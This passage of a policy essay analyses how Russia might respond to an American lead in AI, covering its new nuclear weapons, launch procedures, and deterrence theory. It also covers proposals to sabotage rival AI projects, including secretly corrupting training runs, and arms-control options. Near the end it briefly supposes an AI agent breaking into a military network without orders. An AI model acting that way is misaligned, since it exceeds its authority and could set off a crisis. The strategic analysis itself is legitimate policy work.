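The European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys a wider range of Russian writing. Officers writing in military journals mostly discuss how AI could help run Russia's forces, while foreign policy specialists discuss strategic stability, and the two groups rarely overlap. The survey found fears that AI-guided drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. Ukraine has since shown that even cheap drones can reach nuclear bombers.

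These texts suggest that Moscow would see a large American lead in AI as an extension of a threat it already perceives. Russia's new weapons therefore mostly counter missile defence and may do little against better surveillance.

### Poseidon and Burevestnik

Russia designed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, to cross an ocean and explode off an enemy coast. Its warhead may have a yield of several megatons. Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational in March 2026, although Putin had announced four months earlier that it was ready for deployment. In July the head of the Russian navy said that a submarine able to carry it was already in service, according to RIA Novosti's *Носитель "Посейдона" уже есть в составе ВМФ* (2026). The navy had received that submarine, the Belgorod, in 2022.

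Russia's Poseidon torpedo could in principle restore some of its ability to retaliate, because missile defences cannot stop a torpedo. But at an assumed speed of 100 km/h, Poseidon would take about two and a half days to travel the 6,000 km from Kamchatka to California. Russia would also have few of them. The submarine Belgorod can reportedly carry six, as can a second submarine, the Khabarovsk, which Russia launched in November 2025. Both will be based at the same port in Kamchatka, where one American warhead might destroy them. They would be much safer at sea, but so are Russia's ordinary missile submarines, which can retaliate within an hour.

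Burevestnik is a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. It is meant to fly low for thousands of kilometres and approach from directions that American radars do not cover. In 2019 an attempt to recover one from the sea went wrong and killed five scientists and two soldiers. Cole cites a count of at least 13 tests since 2016, with only two partial successes. A flight on 21 October 2025 seems to have been the first successful long one. In August 2026 Russian ships and aircraft gathered near Novaya Zemlya in the Arctic, apparently for more tests, according to the Barents Observer's *Россия готовится к новому сезону испытаний «Буревестника»* (2026).

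Russia's Burevestnik cruise missile could evade missile defence but might be destroyed before launch. Its probable base, north of Moscow, has nine launch pads in three groups beside a store of nuclear warheads. An analyst found the site in commercial satellite images in 2024, so American planners would not need AI to find it. Unless Russia puts the missile on trucks that leave the base, it would have to launch it before American warheads arrived. For now, the missile is mainly a signal that no missile defence can protect the United States completely.

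Putin's claims about these weapons also deserve some scepticism. Russia called the Kinzhal, another of the six, impossible to intercept, but Ukraine says it has shot some down.

### The Sarmat heavy missile

The Sarmat is a silo missile that can probably carry up to ten warheads and attack over the South Pole, away from the American interceptors in Alaska. It was due in 2018. Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026) reports two successful launches, in April 2022 and May 2026, and at least two failures between them, including one in which the missile exploded in its silo.

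Militarnyi's headline overstates the evidence. Satellite images from June show loading equipment beside an open silo at Uzhur in Siberia, and analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies think crews may have loaded one section of a missile. The commander of Russia's missile forces told Putin in May that the first Sarmat regiment could be in place by the end of 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Slates Sarmat ICBM Deployment for Late 2026* (2026).

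The Sarmat will replace an aging Soviet missile that also carries up to ten warheads, so it preserves a capability that Russia would otherwise lose. It does little to help Russia survive a first strike. Russia could put Sarmats in up to 46 silos, with as many as 460 warheads, and the United States could use 92 warheads to target each silo twice. If each pair had a 96% chance of destroying its silo, as in Press's calculation for a hardened silo, about two missiles would survive on average, with at most 20 warheads between them. Most of the Sarmat's value therefore depends on launching it before the attack lands, and putting so many warheads in each silo gives Russian leaders more reason to launch early.

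### More warheads after New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads under its counting rules. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired, without verification. President Trump said this "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently did not respond before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. An American official later rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal". Russia has indicated that it will keep to the limits for now and plans to reconsider in 2027.

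If Russia abandoned the limits, it could load stored warheads onto missiles and bombers it already has. The table shows the result if it loaded them all, based on estimates by Kristensen and colleagues.

| Weapons | Warheads deployed now | With all stored strategic warheads | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | 892 | 1,092 | Several years |
| Submarine missiles | 704 | 928 | Months |
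| Bombers | 200 | 586 | Hours or days |
| Total | 1,796 | 2,606 | |

This would be a 45% increase, less than the 60% that Korda and Kristensen thought possible in 2023. Nearly half the extra warheads would go to bombers, which are the easiest weapons to destroy on the ground.

Loading more warheads onto submarines would add more to Russia's ability to retaliate. With six warheads on each missile instead of four, a Borei-class submarine could fire 96 instead of 64. Even 64 are too many for America's present interceptors, so the other 32 would matter mainly if America built a much larger missile defence. The extra warheads would not make the submarine harder to find.

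The end of New START may help Russia more by making its launchers easier to hide. The treaty required both countries to share data on their launchers, and barred them from interfering with monitoring satellites or using concealment that hindered verification. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023, and now that the treaty has ended, it no longer bars Russia from covering launchers or dazzling satellites. American information about Russia's force also grows older each year, and an AI system searching for launchers would have fewer confirmed positions to learn from.

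### Higher alert

Russia's silo and submarine missiles are already on high alert, so it could gain more by sending out extra mobile launchers and submarines than by raising alert levels. One more Borei submarine at sea would add at least 64 warheads that an attack on its port could not destroy.

A shortage of money and construction delays make it harder for Russia to respond. Kristensen and colleagues report that work on some missile garrisons has slowed or stalled, and that entire brigades are parked outside on temporary concrete areas. American satellites can see them there because no garage roof covers them. The next Borei-class ballistic missile submarine was due at the end of 2025 and is late.

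Russia could also shorten its launch procedure. An order from Putin reportedly needs approval from either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff. Removing that step would save time and make it harder for an attacker to block retaliation by killing a few people, but would also remove a check on a mistaken or reckless order. The Perimeter system already provides for retaliation if the leadership is lost, so Russia has less need than China to take this risk.

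In December 2024 Putin called for shorter-range nuclear forces to stay on constant alert. There is no sign that crews have fitted warheads to these weapons in normal times. Doing so would frighten European governments but add little to Russia's ability to retaliate against the United States.

### Attacking satellites

Destroying satellites is Russia's most direct answer to better surveillance. On 23 November 2026, German media reported that NATO intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S before the end of the year. German officials would not confirm this, and the Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded (Cook, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*, 2026). The Kremlin also dismissed them (The Moscow Times, *Kremlin Dismisses Reports About Alleged Nuclear-Armed Satellite Launch*, 2026).

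Reports that Russia is developing a nuclear weapon to put in orbit are plausible, since American officials have warned about one since 2024. But a Russian satellite that analysts connect with the project was spinning out of control in April 2025. Putting the weapon in orbit would also break the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which Russia has joined.

Even if the weapon worked, it might not blind the United States quickly enough. When the United States exploded a nuclear weapon in space in 1962, several satellites failed, mostly over the following weeks and months as radiation damaged them. To protect Russian launchers, the weapon would have to disable satellites within minutes. The explosion would be more useful against orbiting interceptors if Russia could set it off long before a war, but that would be an extraordinary provocation. The weapon is a worse way to protect Russia's ability to retaliate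 than moving launchers under cover, though it is a powerful threat to an economy that depends on satellites.

### Relying on Chinese technology

Russia can get some AI from China. At a summit in May 2026, the two countries pledged closer cooperation on AI, including its military uses, and Moscow said it hoped to run its main AI model on Chinese chips, according to Lozinskaya (2026). The summit also showed the limits of the partnership. Putin failed to get Xi's approval for a gas pipeline he badly wanted, and China would not endorse his war in Ukraine. China is also short of chips itself.

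Chinese AI could still be useful to Russia, which does not need the best AI to hide launchers. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia applies AI selectively where it helps on the battlefield. A Chinese model could help plan launcher routes, design decoys or check Russian networks for flaws. Using one in nuclear command would be riskier, since Beijing might learn how the system worked. Even with Chinese help, Russia would still rely on submarines and mobile launchers to retaliate.

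### The attack on the bomber bases

Ukraine's security service spent 18 months preparing the drone attack of 1 June 2025. It hid small drones in cargo trucks and launched them inside Russia, near air bases. Four Tu-95 bombers burned at Olenegorsk in the Arctic and three at Belaya in Siberia. An eighth was reportedly damaged.

CSIS cites a much larger estimate, that Ukraine may have damaged or destroyed up to 70% of Russia's operational strategic bombers. That figure seems to be based on the assumption that much of the fleet already could not fly, and it seems to include the shorter-range Tu-22M3. If Russia lost seven or eight of its 60 or so long-range bombers, that would be about one in eight.

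Either way, the attack barely affected Russia's ability to retaliate. About 200 of its 1,796 deployed warheads are assigned to bombers, which do not normally carry them. But the attack did show that aircraft in the open are vulnerable even thousands of kilometres from the enemy. Ukraine did not need advanced satellites because air bases are easy to find, whereas a missile truck in a forest is a far harder target.

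Russia's 2024 policy gave Moscow grounds to treat the attack as a nuclear matter. Its clause on actions that would disrupt a nuclear response could apply. Another clause treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both. A third covers the mass launch of drones that cross Russia's border, but these drones took off inside Russia. These clauses describe when Russia may use nuclear weapons but do not commit it to using them.

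Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine's drone attack on its bomber bases. Putin told Trump by phone that he would have to respond, and Russia bombarded Ukrainian cities with conventional missiles and drones. Kristensen and colleagues report that Russia has since moved most of its Tu-95 bombers to Ukrainka, a base in the Far East, while its Tu-160s are scattered and no longer use Belaya. Ukrainka's distance from Ukraine helps protect the Tu-95s from drones, but gathering so many at one base would make an American first strike easier. Russia's leaders seem to have worried more about the war they were fighting than about a sudden attack by the United States.

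The case is weak evidence about how Russia would react to an American threat, because Ukraine could not follow the attack with hundreds of nuclear warheads and Russia lost weapons it could do without. Russia also did not respond with nuclear weapons in two similar cases, when Ukrainian drones probably damaged a Tu-95 at Engels in December 2022 and hit a missile-warning radar near Armavir in May 2024. But even if every such attack had a 20% chance of provoking nuclear use, there would be a 51% chance that three attacks provoked none. These cases are good evidence that Moscow does not apply its written policy automatically, but they do not show that it would hold back if American forces started destroying missile submarines.

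### Confidence or a faster trigger

One forecast is that Russia will stay confident and change little. SCEEUS's *The end of nuclear arms control?* quotes Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov as saying, before New START expired, that "we know how to ensure our country's defence capability". Russia has also said it will observe the treaty limits for now, which gives the forecast some support. In 2020 US Strategic Command predicted a large increase in Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, but the increase had not happened by March 2026. Perry World House (2026) adds that armed forces absorb AI slowly, which would give Russia time to see the danger coming.

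The more worrying forecast is that Russia will threaten nuclear use early, since a state that expects to lose a conventional war has more reason to do so. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, published by the Polish research institute PISM, interprets the 2024 policy partly as a sign that Russia's conventional forces have weakened. In November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that massive non-nuclear attacks that caused catastrophes could make a preventive nuclear strike possible. Medvedev makes such threats regularly and does not control the weapons, so his article is weak evidence of actual launch plans.

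Early warning of a missile attack is a more serious concern. Russia's last Soviet-designed warning satellites failed in 2014, and it did not launch the first replacement until November 2015. In the meantime it relied on ground radars, and there was no public sign that it adopted a more dangerous posture. That is reassuring, but at the time Russia did not fear that AI was helping the United States track its launchers.

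Suppose the newer satellites wore out too, and Russia first detected American warheads by radar when they were 6,000 km away. At 7 km a second, they would arrive in about 14 minutes. If Russia needed 20 minutes to detect an attack, decide and launch, as in the earlier example of a cyberattack, it would be about six minutes too late. It could accept that it might lose its silo missiles and rely on its submarines and mobile launchers, or it could cut steps from the procedure. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025) reports that Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that states afraid of AI attacks on their command systems may cut steps.

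A calm Russian response is more likely in peacetime, at least while Russia's submarines and mobile launchers remain hard to find. Russia can send out more of them at modest cost. The danger would be greatest in a crisis if Russia's warning satellites had failed or its engineers had found American malware in the command network. Officers might then have only a few minutes to decide whether a radar signal was real and act on it, and having thousands of warheads would not help them judge the signal.

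## Whether American leadership is itself destabilising

Chinese and Russian leaders do not have to be right about American capabilities to react to them dangerously. If fear of AI led them to cut steps from a launch procedure, a false alarm would be more likely to start a war, even if American satellites could never have found their launchers. Some writers therefore argue that a large American lead in AI would be dangerous in itself, whatever a president meant to do with it. The argument has four steps:

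1. China or Russia comes to believe that the United States will soon be able to disarm it.
2. Washington cannot convince it that the United States would leave this ability unused.
3. Its response makes war more likely.
4. The added danger is greater than the danger of a Chinese lead or of near parity.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, make a similar case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They argue that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the first country to develop it will not "rule the world", because rivals could still destroy that country. If AGI breaks deterrence, it endangers international security whichever country gets it first. They do not claim to know which will happen. They point out that nuclear weapons rely on old, simple technology and are not connected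 to a network, though an attacker might still hack the systems that carry launch orders.

### The reciprocal fear of attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling described how two sides can end up fighting when neither wants to. A householder with a gun comes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

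Suppose that striking first costs a state a, because some enemy weapons survive, and that suffering a first strike costs it b. Peace costs nothing. If the state waits, and puts the chance of an attack at p, its expected cost is p × b. Striking first is cheaper when

p > a ÷ b

Suppose b is 100. If the United States would lose 90 by striking first, because most Chinese missiles would survive, a president should strike only when more than 90% sure that China is about to attack. If AI helped the United States destroy most of those missiles and cut the loss to 20, the threshold would fall to 20%. The earlier calculation about limiting damage used the same rule but measured the loss in warheads.

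China's own threshold would barely change. A Chinese first strike could not destroy American submarines at sea, so China's loss from striking first would still be about 90. But if Chinese leaders knew that an American president might strike at a threshold of 20%, they would have more reason to expect an attack in any crisis.

| Who could nearly disarm the other by striking first | American threshold | Chinese threshold |
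|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90% | 90% |
| Only the United States | 20% | 90% |
| Both | 20% | 20% |

The danger is greatest when each side could disarm the other, because each government's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. A one-sided American advantage is less dangerous, but still much more dangerous than if neither side could disarm the other.

In a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might at first put the chance of a Chinese nuclear attack at 10%. If China, worried about its launchers, then moved them out of their garages, American analysts might be unable to tell whether it was protecting them or preparing to fire them, and might raise their estimate to 25%. Even though neither government wanted a war, the president would now have a reason to strike if the threshold for striking were 20%, but not if it were 90%.

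The temptation to strike first is probably weaker than the model implies. A president could not know in advance how great the losses from a first strike would be. If the strike had an 80% chance of working, with a loss of 20, and a 20% chance of failing, with a loss of 90, the average loss would be 34 and the threshold would rise to 34%. The president might also find a loss of 20 unacceptable while diplomacy could still prevent any loss, as Kennedy seems to have done in 1961. And American strength might make China less likely to attack, which would lower p.

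### Whether rivals think the danger is close

Chinese military researchers worry that AI will expose their missiles, but there is less evidence that they expect this to happen soon. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. They think spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country dominate.

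His forecast would be less reassuring if AI began to automate AI research. If that made American models improve much faster than Chinese ones, Beijing's view could change within months.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that a small lead would probably not be enough for domination. If AI progress came in numbered levels, a country at level 30 might overwhelm one at level 15 but not one at level 29. The trailing country could also catch up by stealing the leader's model. The paper rates AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the best-funded foreign spies.

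*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that a rival might doubt: whether AI can give any country a decisive advantage, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chances of these at 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. They would then put the chance that the United States would one day use AI to subjugate China at 15%. That is alarming, but far below the near certainty that would justify starting a nuclear war.

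Rivals may also treat a company's achievements as the government's. Patell and Guest cite research showing that after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Promises by the Pentagon alone might therefore not reassure Beijing.

### Why reassurance is hard

Promising not to attack requires no sacrifice, so an aggressive government would promise it too. Governments usually try to make their promises believable by sacrificing something, but Patell and Guest find that a decisive lead in AI would undermine most ways of doing this.

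Suppose the United States spent $50 billion on a gesture of goodwill. A peaceful US government would pay this to avoid being attacked while it built up its lead. An aggressive one would pay at least as willingly, since it would gain safety now and domination later, so the payment would not help China tell which kind of government it faced.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it exceeds the gain. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving China, particularly if the deception worked. Governments usually punish one another by withholding trade or cooperation, but a country with overwhelming power might need neither.

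American intentions could also change. A president who sincerely promised restraint in 2026 could not bind whoever won the election in 2028, and people sometimes want more power once they can have it. America's behaviour today, when it depends on allies and trade, is weak evidence of how it would behave if it no longer needed them.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure about American capabilities, as China is now. In the example above, if diplomacy and new laws halved China's estimate of the chance that the United States would use its advantage, from 50% to 25%, the overall chance would fall from 15% to 7.5%. A rival that expected to catch up within five years would need reassurance only for those five years.

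### How frightened states might respond

Some Chinese and Russian responses to an American lead in AI, such as sending more submarines to sea, would make the two countries safer without pressuring anyone to act quickly. Others protect the ability to retaliate but make an accidental war more likely.

Goldstein and Salib describe several of these. A government afraid that drones would assassinate its leader could let more people order a launch. It could also build a system that launched automatically unless it received a coded signal at regular intervals. A weak state might threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil, hoping the smoke would disrupt the world's climate. Missile defence could not stop this because there would be no missile to intercept.

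Such measures would greatly raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. If a government gave launch authority to 12 commanders, and each had a one in 1,000 chance of misusing it in any year, the chance of at least one unauthorised launch in a decade would be 11%.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) argues that the more confident states are in their second-strike capability, the less likely they are to use AI dangerously in their nuclear forces. A confident state gains little from a faster but less reliable warning system, while an insecure one may accept the risk. Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be more tempted than the United States. If he is right, an American lead would make automation less attractive to the United States and more attractive to China and Russia.

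Horowitz says his argument is theoretical, because armed forces have only begun to use AI in this area. It has some historical support, since the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its leaders in a sudden attack. But Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, even though it has one of the most secure nuclear forces in the world. Horowitz suggests that weakness in conventional weapons may explain Russia's interest in such systems.

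He thinks the danger will be greatest while people trust AI more than its performance justifies. In experiments he cites, people monitoring a system with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong. An officer watching for missiles could make the same mistakes.

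But there are also good reasons to expect caution. Leaders want to control their own nuclear weapons, and armed forces test critical systems thoroughly. AI could even give leaders more time. If software alerted Chinese leaders to a submarine-launched missile two minutes sooner, they would have about ten minutes to decide instead of eight.

An American lead could also cause wars without weakening nuclear deterrence. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with far better AI to win proxy wars more easily, and so to start more of them. If that country avoided invading nuclear-armed states, the risk of all-out nuclear war might not rise much, but countries such as Ukraine or Taiwan would still be at risk of proxy wars.

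### Sabotaging the leader's AI

A rival that feared falling behind could attack the leader's AI projects instead of its nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which the threat of sabotage by rivals discourages states from making an aggressive bid to dominate through AI. The sabotage could range from secretly corrupting a model's training to bombing data centres.

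Schelling's rule helps to explain why sabotage is more tempting than nuclear war. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm to China from American domination at 80 and from a nuclear war at 90. They would have no reason to start a nuclear war to prevent domination, even if domination were certain. But if they rated the harm from attempting sabotage at only 5 and it worked half the time, it would be worth trying once the chance of domination passed 12.5%. In the earlier example, that chance was 15% before Washington reassured China and 7.5% afterwards, so sabotage would have been worth trying only before the reassurance.

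| Kind of sabotage | Chance of domination above which it is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Costs 5, works half the time | 12.5% |
| The same, with a one in ten risk of nuclear war | 35% |
| Costs 5, works one time in ten, no risk of nuclear war | 62.5% |

The numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter. Secret, untraceable hacking is the most tempting kind of sabotage, while missile attacks on data centres carry a much greater risk of war.

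Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr has since summarised their objections. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to attack, because no obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for domination. A country that reached superintelligence quickly might also be able to block the attack. Both countries would nervously watch each other's laboratories, a situation the three researchers called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

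Mazarr adds that the Cold War analogy is misleading. Mutual assured destruction was stable because neither side could succeed by attacking first, whereas a policy of sabotage depends on both sides being ready to attack first.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea by arguing that intelligence agencies and military hackers already have orders to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, so they need little encouragement. It adds that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. These are good reasons to expect sabotage, but not to expect it to keep the peace. If American engineers found a corrupted training run, they might not know whether China, a criminal or a careless colleague had caused it.

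RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China as a game. If they play only once, both choose sabotage, although their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so each can retaliate for sabotage and reward restraint. Later versions of the model include repeated interaction, along with sudden new weapons and pre-emptive strikes.

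Defenders could make sabotage less useful. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller of RAND recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering an enemy's AI-enabled forces, rather than race to AGI or slow it down. Mazarr likewise suggests dispersing, hiding and protecting data centres. In the table above, cutting the chance of successful sabotage from one in two to one in ten raises the threshold from 12.5% to 62.5%.

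A more resilient AI industry would not threaten any country's missiles, though China might dislike having fewer ways to slow a rival. Countering enemy forces without causing alarm is harder, because a radar satellite that can find Chinese anti-ship missiles may also find the launchers of Chinese nuclear missiles.

### Earlier American advantages

The United States has had large nuclear advantages before, and none led to a nuclear war. The Soviet Union did not attack during the American monopoly of 1945 to 1949, or in the 1950s, when American bombers far outnumbered its own. Russia and China did not start a war with the United States after it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, or after Lieber and Press argued in 2006 that American primacy was near.

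The record is encouraging but short. If each of these four periods had carried a one in ten chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all four without one would still have been 66%. The Soviet response to inferiority was also dangerous at least once. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for his shortage of long-range weapons, and the crisis that followed probably came closer to nuclear war than any other.

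Another reply is that America's rivals would arm anyway, since China had other reasons to begin its build-up. This weakens the claim that an American lead causes the arms race, but it is less relevant to alert levels and launch procedures, which depend more directly on whether leaders think their weapons would survive an attack.

### An American lead, a Chinese lead or near parity

The United States has to compare the risks of leading with those of the alternatives. The table compares three cases, with "large" meaning a lead of several years in usable AI.

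| | Large American lead | Large Chinese lead | Near parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces most at risk | China's mobile launchers and submarines | American silos and bombers, but not submarines at sea | China's, slightly |
| Who might gain by striking first in a crisis | The United States | Probably nobody | Probably nobody |
| Most dangerous likely response by the laggard | Faster launch procedures, or sabotage of American AI | Sabotage of Chinese AI, or force to stop it | None, but both may cut safety testing |
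| Time to make AI safe | More, if Washington uses its lead to slow down | More, if Beijing does | Least |
| Risk of a conventional war over Taiwan | Lower if China is deterred, higher if Washington becomes bolder | Highest | Similar to today |

A Chinese lead would threaten the American deterrent less than an American lead would threaten China's, because American submarines on patrol are much harder to find than Chinese ones. China could also use its lead in AI to hide its own forces, which would make an American first strike less tempting.

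A Chinese lead could also be dangerous. Goldstein and Salib think the United States could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A stronger China might therefore take risks that lead to a conventional war, which could then become nuclear.

American leaders might also react dangerously to falling behind. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants in an exercise discussed what the United States should do if China reached AGI first. How seriously they considered measures that could destabilise a crisis depended on what they thought China would gain. Those who worried more about China than about threats to humanity tended to favour countering China's progress. The exercise shows that American officials might feel the same pressures as Chinese ones, although it does not predict what they would do.

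Near parity leaves both deterrents safest but may encourage an AI race in which both countries put speed ahead of safety. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that the United States needs a healthy lead to have a "margin of error" during the most dangerous period. A country six months ahead could pause for three months to fix a faulty model and still be ahead, whereas a country level with its rival would fall behind.

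Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing to get a lead destroys the time that the lead is supposed to provide. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrives. They illustrate the choice with a simple game, in which higher numbers are better and the American result comes first:

| | China does not race | China races |
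|---|---|---|
| The United States does not race | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| The United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do better if neither races (a payoff of 3 each) than if both do (1 each). But each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though these payoffs already include the dangers of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that racing might be justified against an opponent who is certain to race. Their case against racing therefore depends on the United States being able to influence China's choice, through agreements or deterrence.

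If losing the race were better than both countries racing, perhaps because a race would probably end in catastrophe, the best response to a racing opponent would be to hold back. Aschenbrenner would reject that ranking, since he thinks the survival of the free world depends on winning.

A large American lead looks the worst of the three cases if the only test is whether anyone gains from striking first. The order is much less clear when conventional wars and AI accidents are included. A lead of a few months in AI models, like the one the United States has today, is close to parity for nuclear forces. It gives Washington some room to be careful, but not enough time to build the satellites and interceptors that would frighten China most.

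### Whether the United States could lead without threatening

The United States could keep its lead in AI while giving up some of the weapons AI might help it build, such as space-based missile interceptors. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned these, and a new ban would be fairly easy to verify, because the United States could not hide thousands of interceptors in orbit and Russian and Chinese radars could watch it test them. It could disguise a few as other satellites, so the three countries might need to inspect some satellites before launch.

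Agreeing would save Washington the largest cost of a system like Golden Dome. Washington could also ask China to stop its work on orbiting weapons and perhaps to limit its warheads. The Trump administration is unlikely to make this offer while Golden Dome is a priority. If AI made interceptors cheap, the offer would become more valuable to China, but the United States would give up more by making it.

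A ban on tracking mobile launchers would do more to protect China's deterrent but would be almost impossible to verify. American satellites watch Chinese ships, airfields and conventional missiles for good military reasons, and nobody outside the Pentagon could check whether its software also looked for nuclear launchers. A promise to keep American attack submarines away from Chinese missile submarines would be no easier to verify, because China cannot reliably detect the American submarines. Washington would also lose early warning that China was preparing to attack, so it has little reason to agree.

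Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Nobody could verify the intention behind such a promise, but Washington would give up little by making it, and it might provide a starting point for talks.

A law requiring a vote in Congress before the president could start a nuclear war would be more convincing, because it would make a surprise attack much harder and China could read it for itself. Patell and Guest warn that the wording matters. A 2014 war powers bill covered combat operations lasting more than a week, but a disarming strike might take an hour. Presidents would probably resist a stricter law, partly because allies rely on the American threat to use nuclear weapons to defend them. Avoiding a preventive war might still be a good enough reason to accept such a law.

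Patell and Guest also consider placing American AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked. China could easily check that the chips were there. But the chips would deter an attack only if Washington valued them more than victory, and an aggressive United States might try to take them back. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

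"Active shields" are weapons designed so that they can fire only in response to aggression. That limit might reassure a rival about attack drones, but it would not work for missile defence, because an interceptor that fires only at incoming missiles could still help a first strike by stopping the retaliation.

Presidents Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement on human control covered only the use of nuclear weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this will work.

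Both governments have a simple reason to agree to require human approval for nuclear strikes, because neither wants a machine to start a war. But outsiders cannot see how much a system does by itself, and engineers could change the software after an inspection. Horowitz notes that states unsure they could retaliate after a first strike may be the least willing to accept such a rule. The rule also would not reduce the fear of a disarming first strike, because a human could approve one planned almost entirely by AI.

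An agreement on accidents may be more practical. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that they also created a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Officials can test a communication channel by using it, and both sides would benefit from having one if an AI agent broke into a military network without orders. The harder part would be persuading the other side that the break-in was an accident.

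Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would share information about autonomous systems they had deployed, so that an accident would be less likely to look like an attack. He thinks the agreement would work best in peacetime. The US government might worry about revealing too much, or about helping China make its own systems more reliable.

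**The Shenzhen declaration.** Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text of the four-point declaration that the three presidents agreed on 19 November 2026. In the last point, they promise the dialogue on nuclear risks and reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The declaration does not mention AI, missile defence or any limit on weapons, so there is almost nothing to verify except whether the dialogue takes place.

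Signing was easy for the United States because it gave up nothing. Trump said before the meeting that the three countries were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing nuclear weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit* (2026). Reuters reports that Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association welcomed the statement on nuclear war but called for "action on disarmament diplomacy".

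Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that the sentence about nuclear war comes from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed on it in 1985. Two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022, but Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and within days Putin put his nuclear forces on higher alert.
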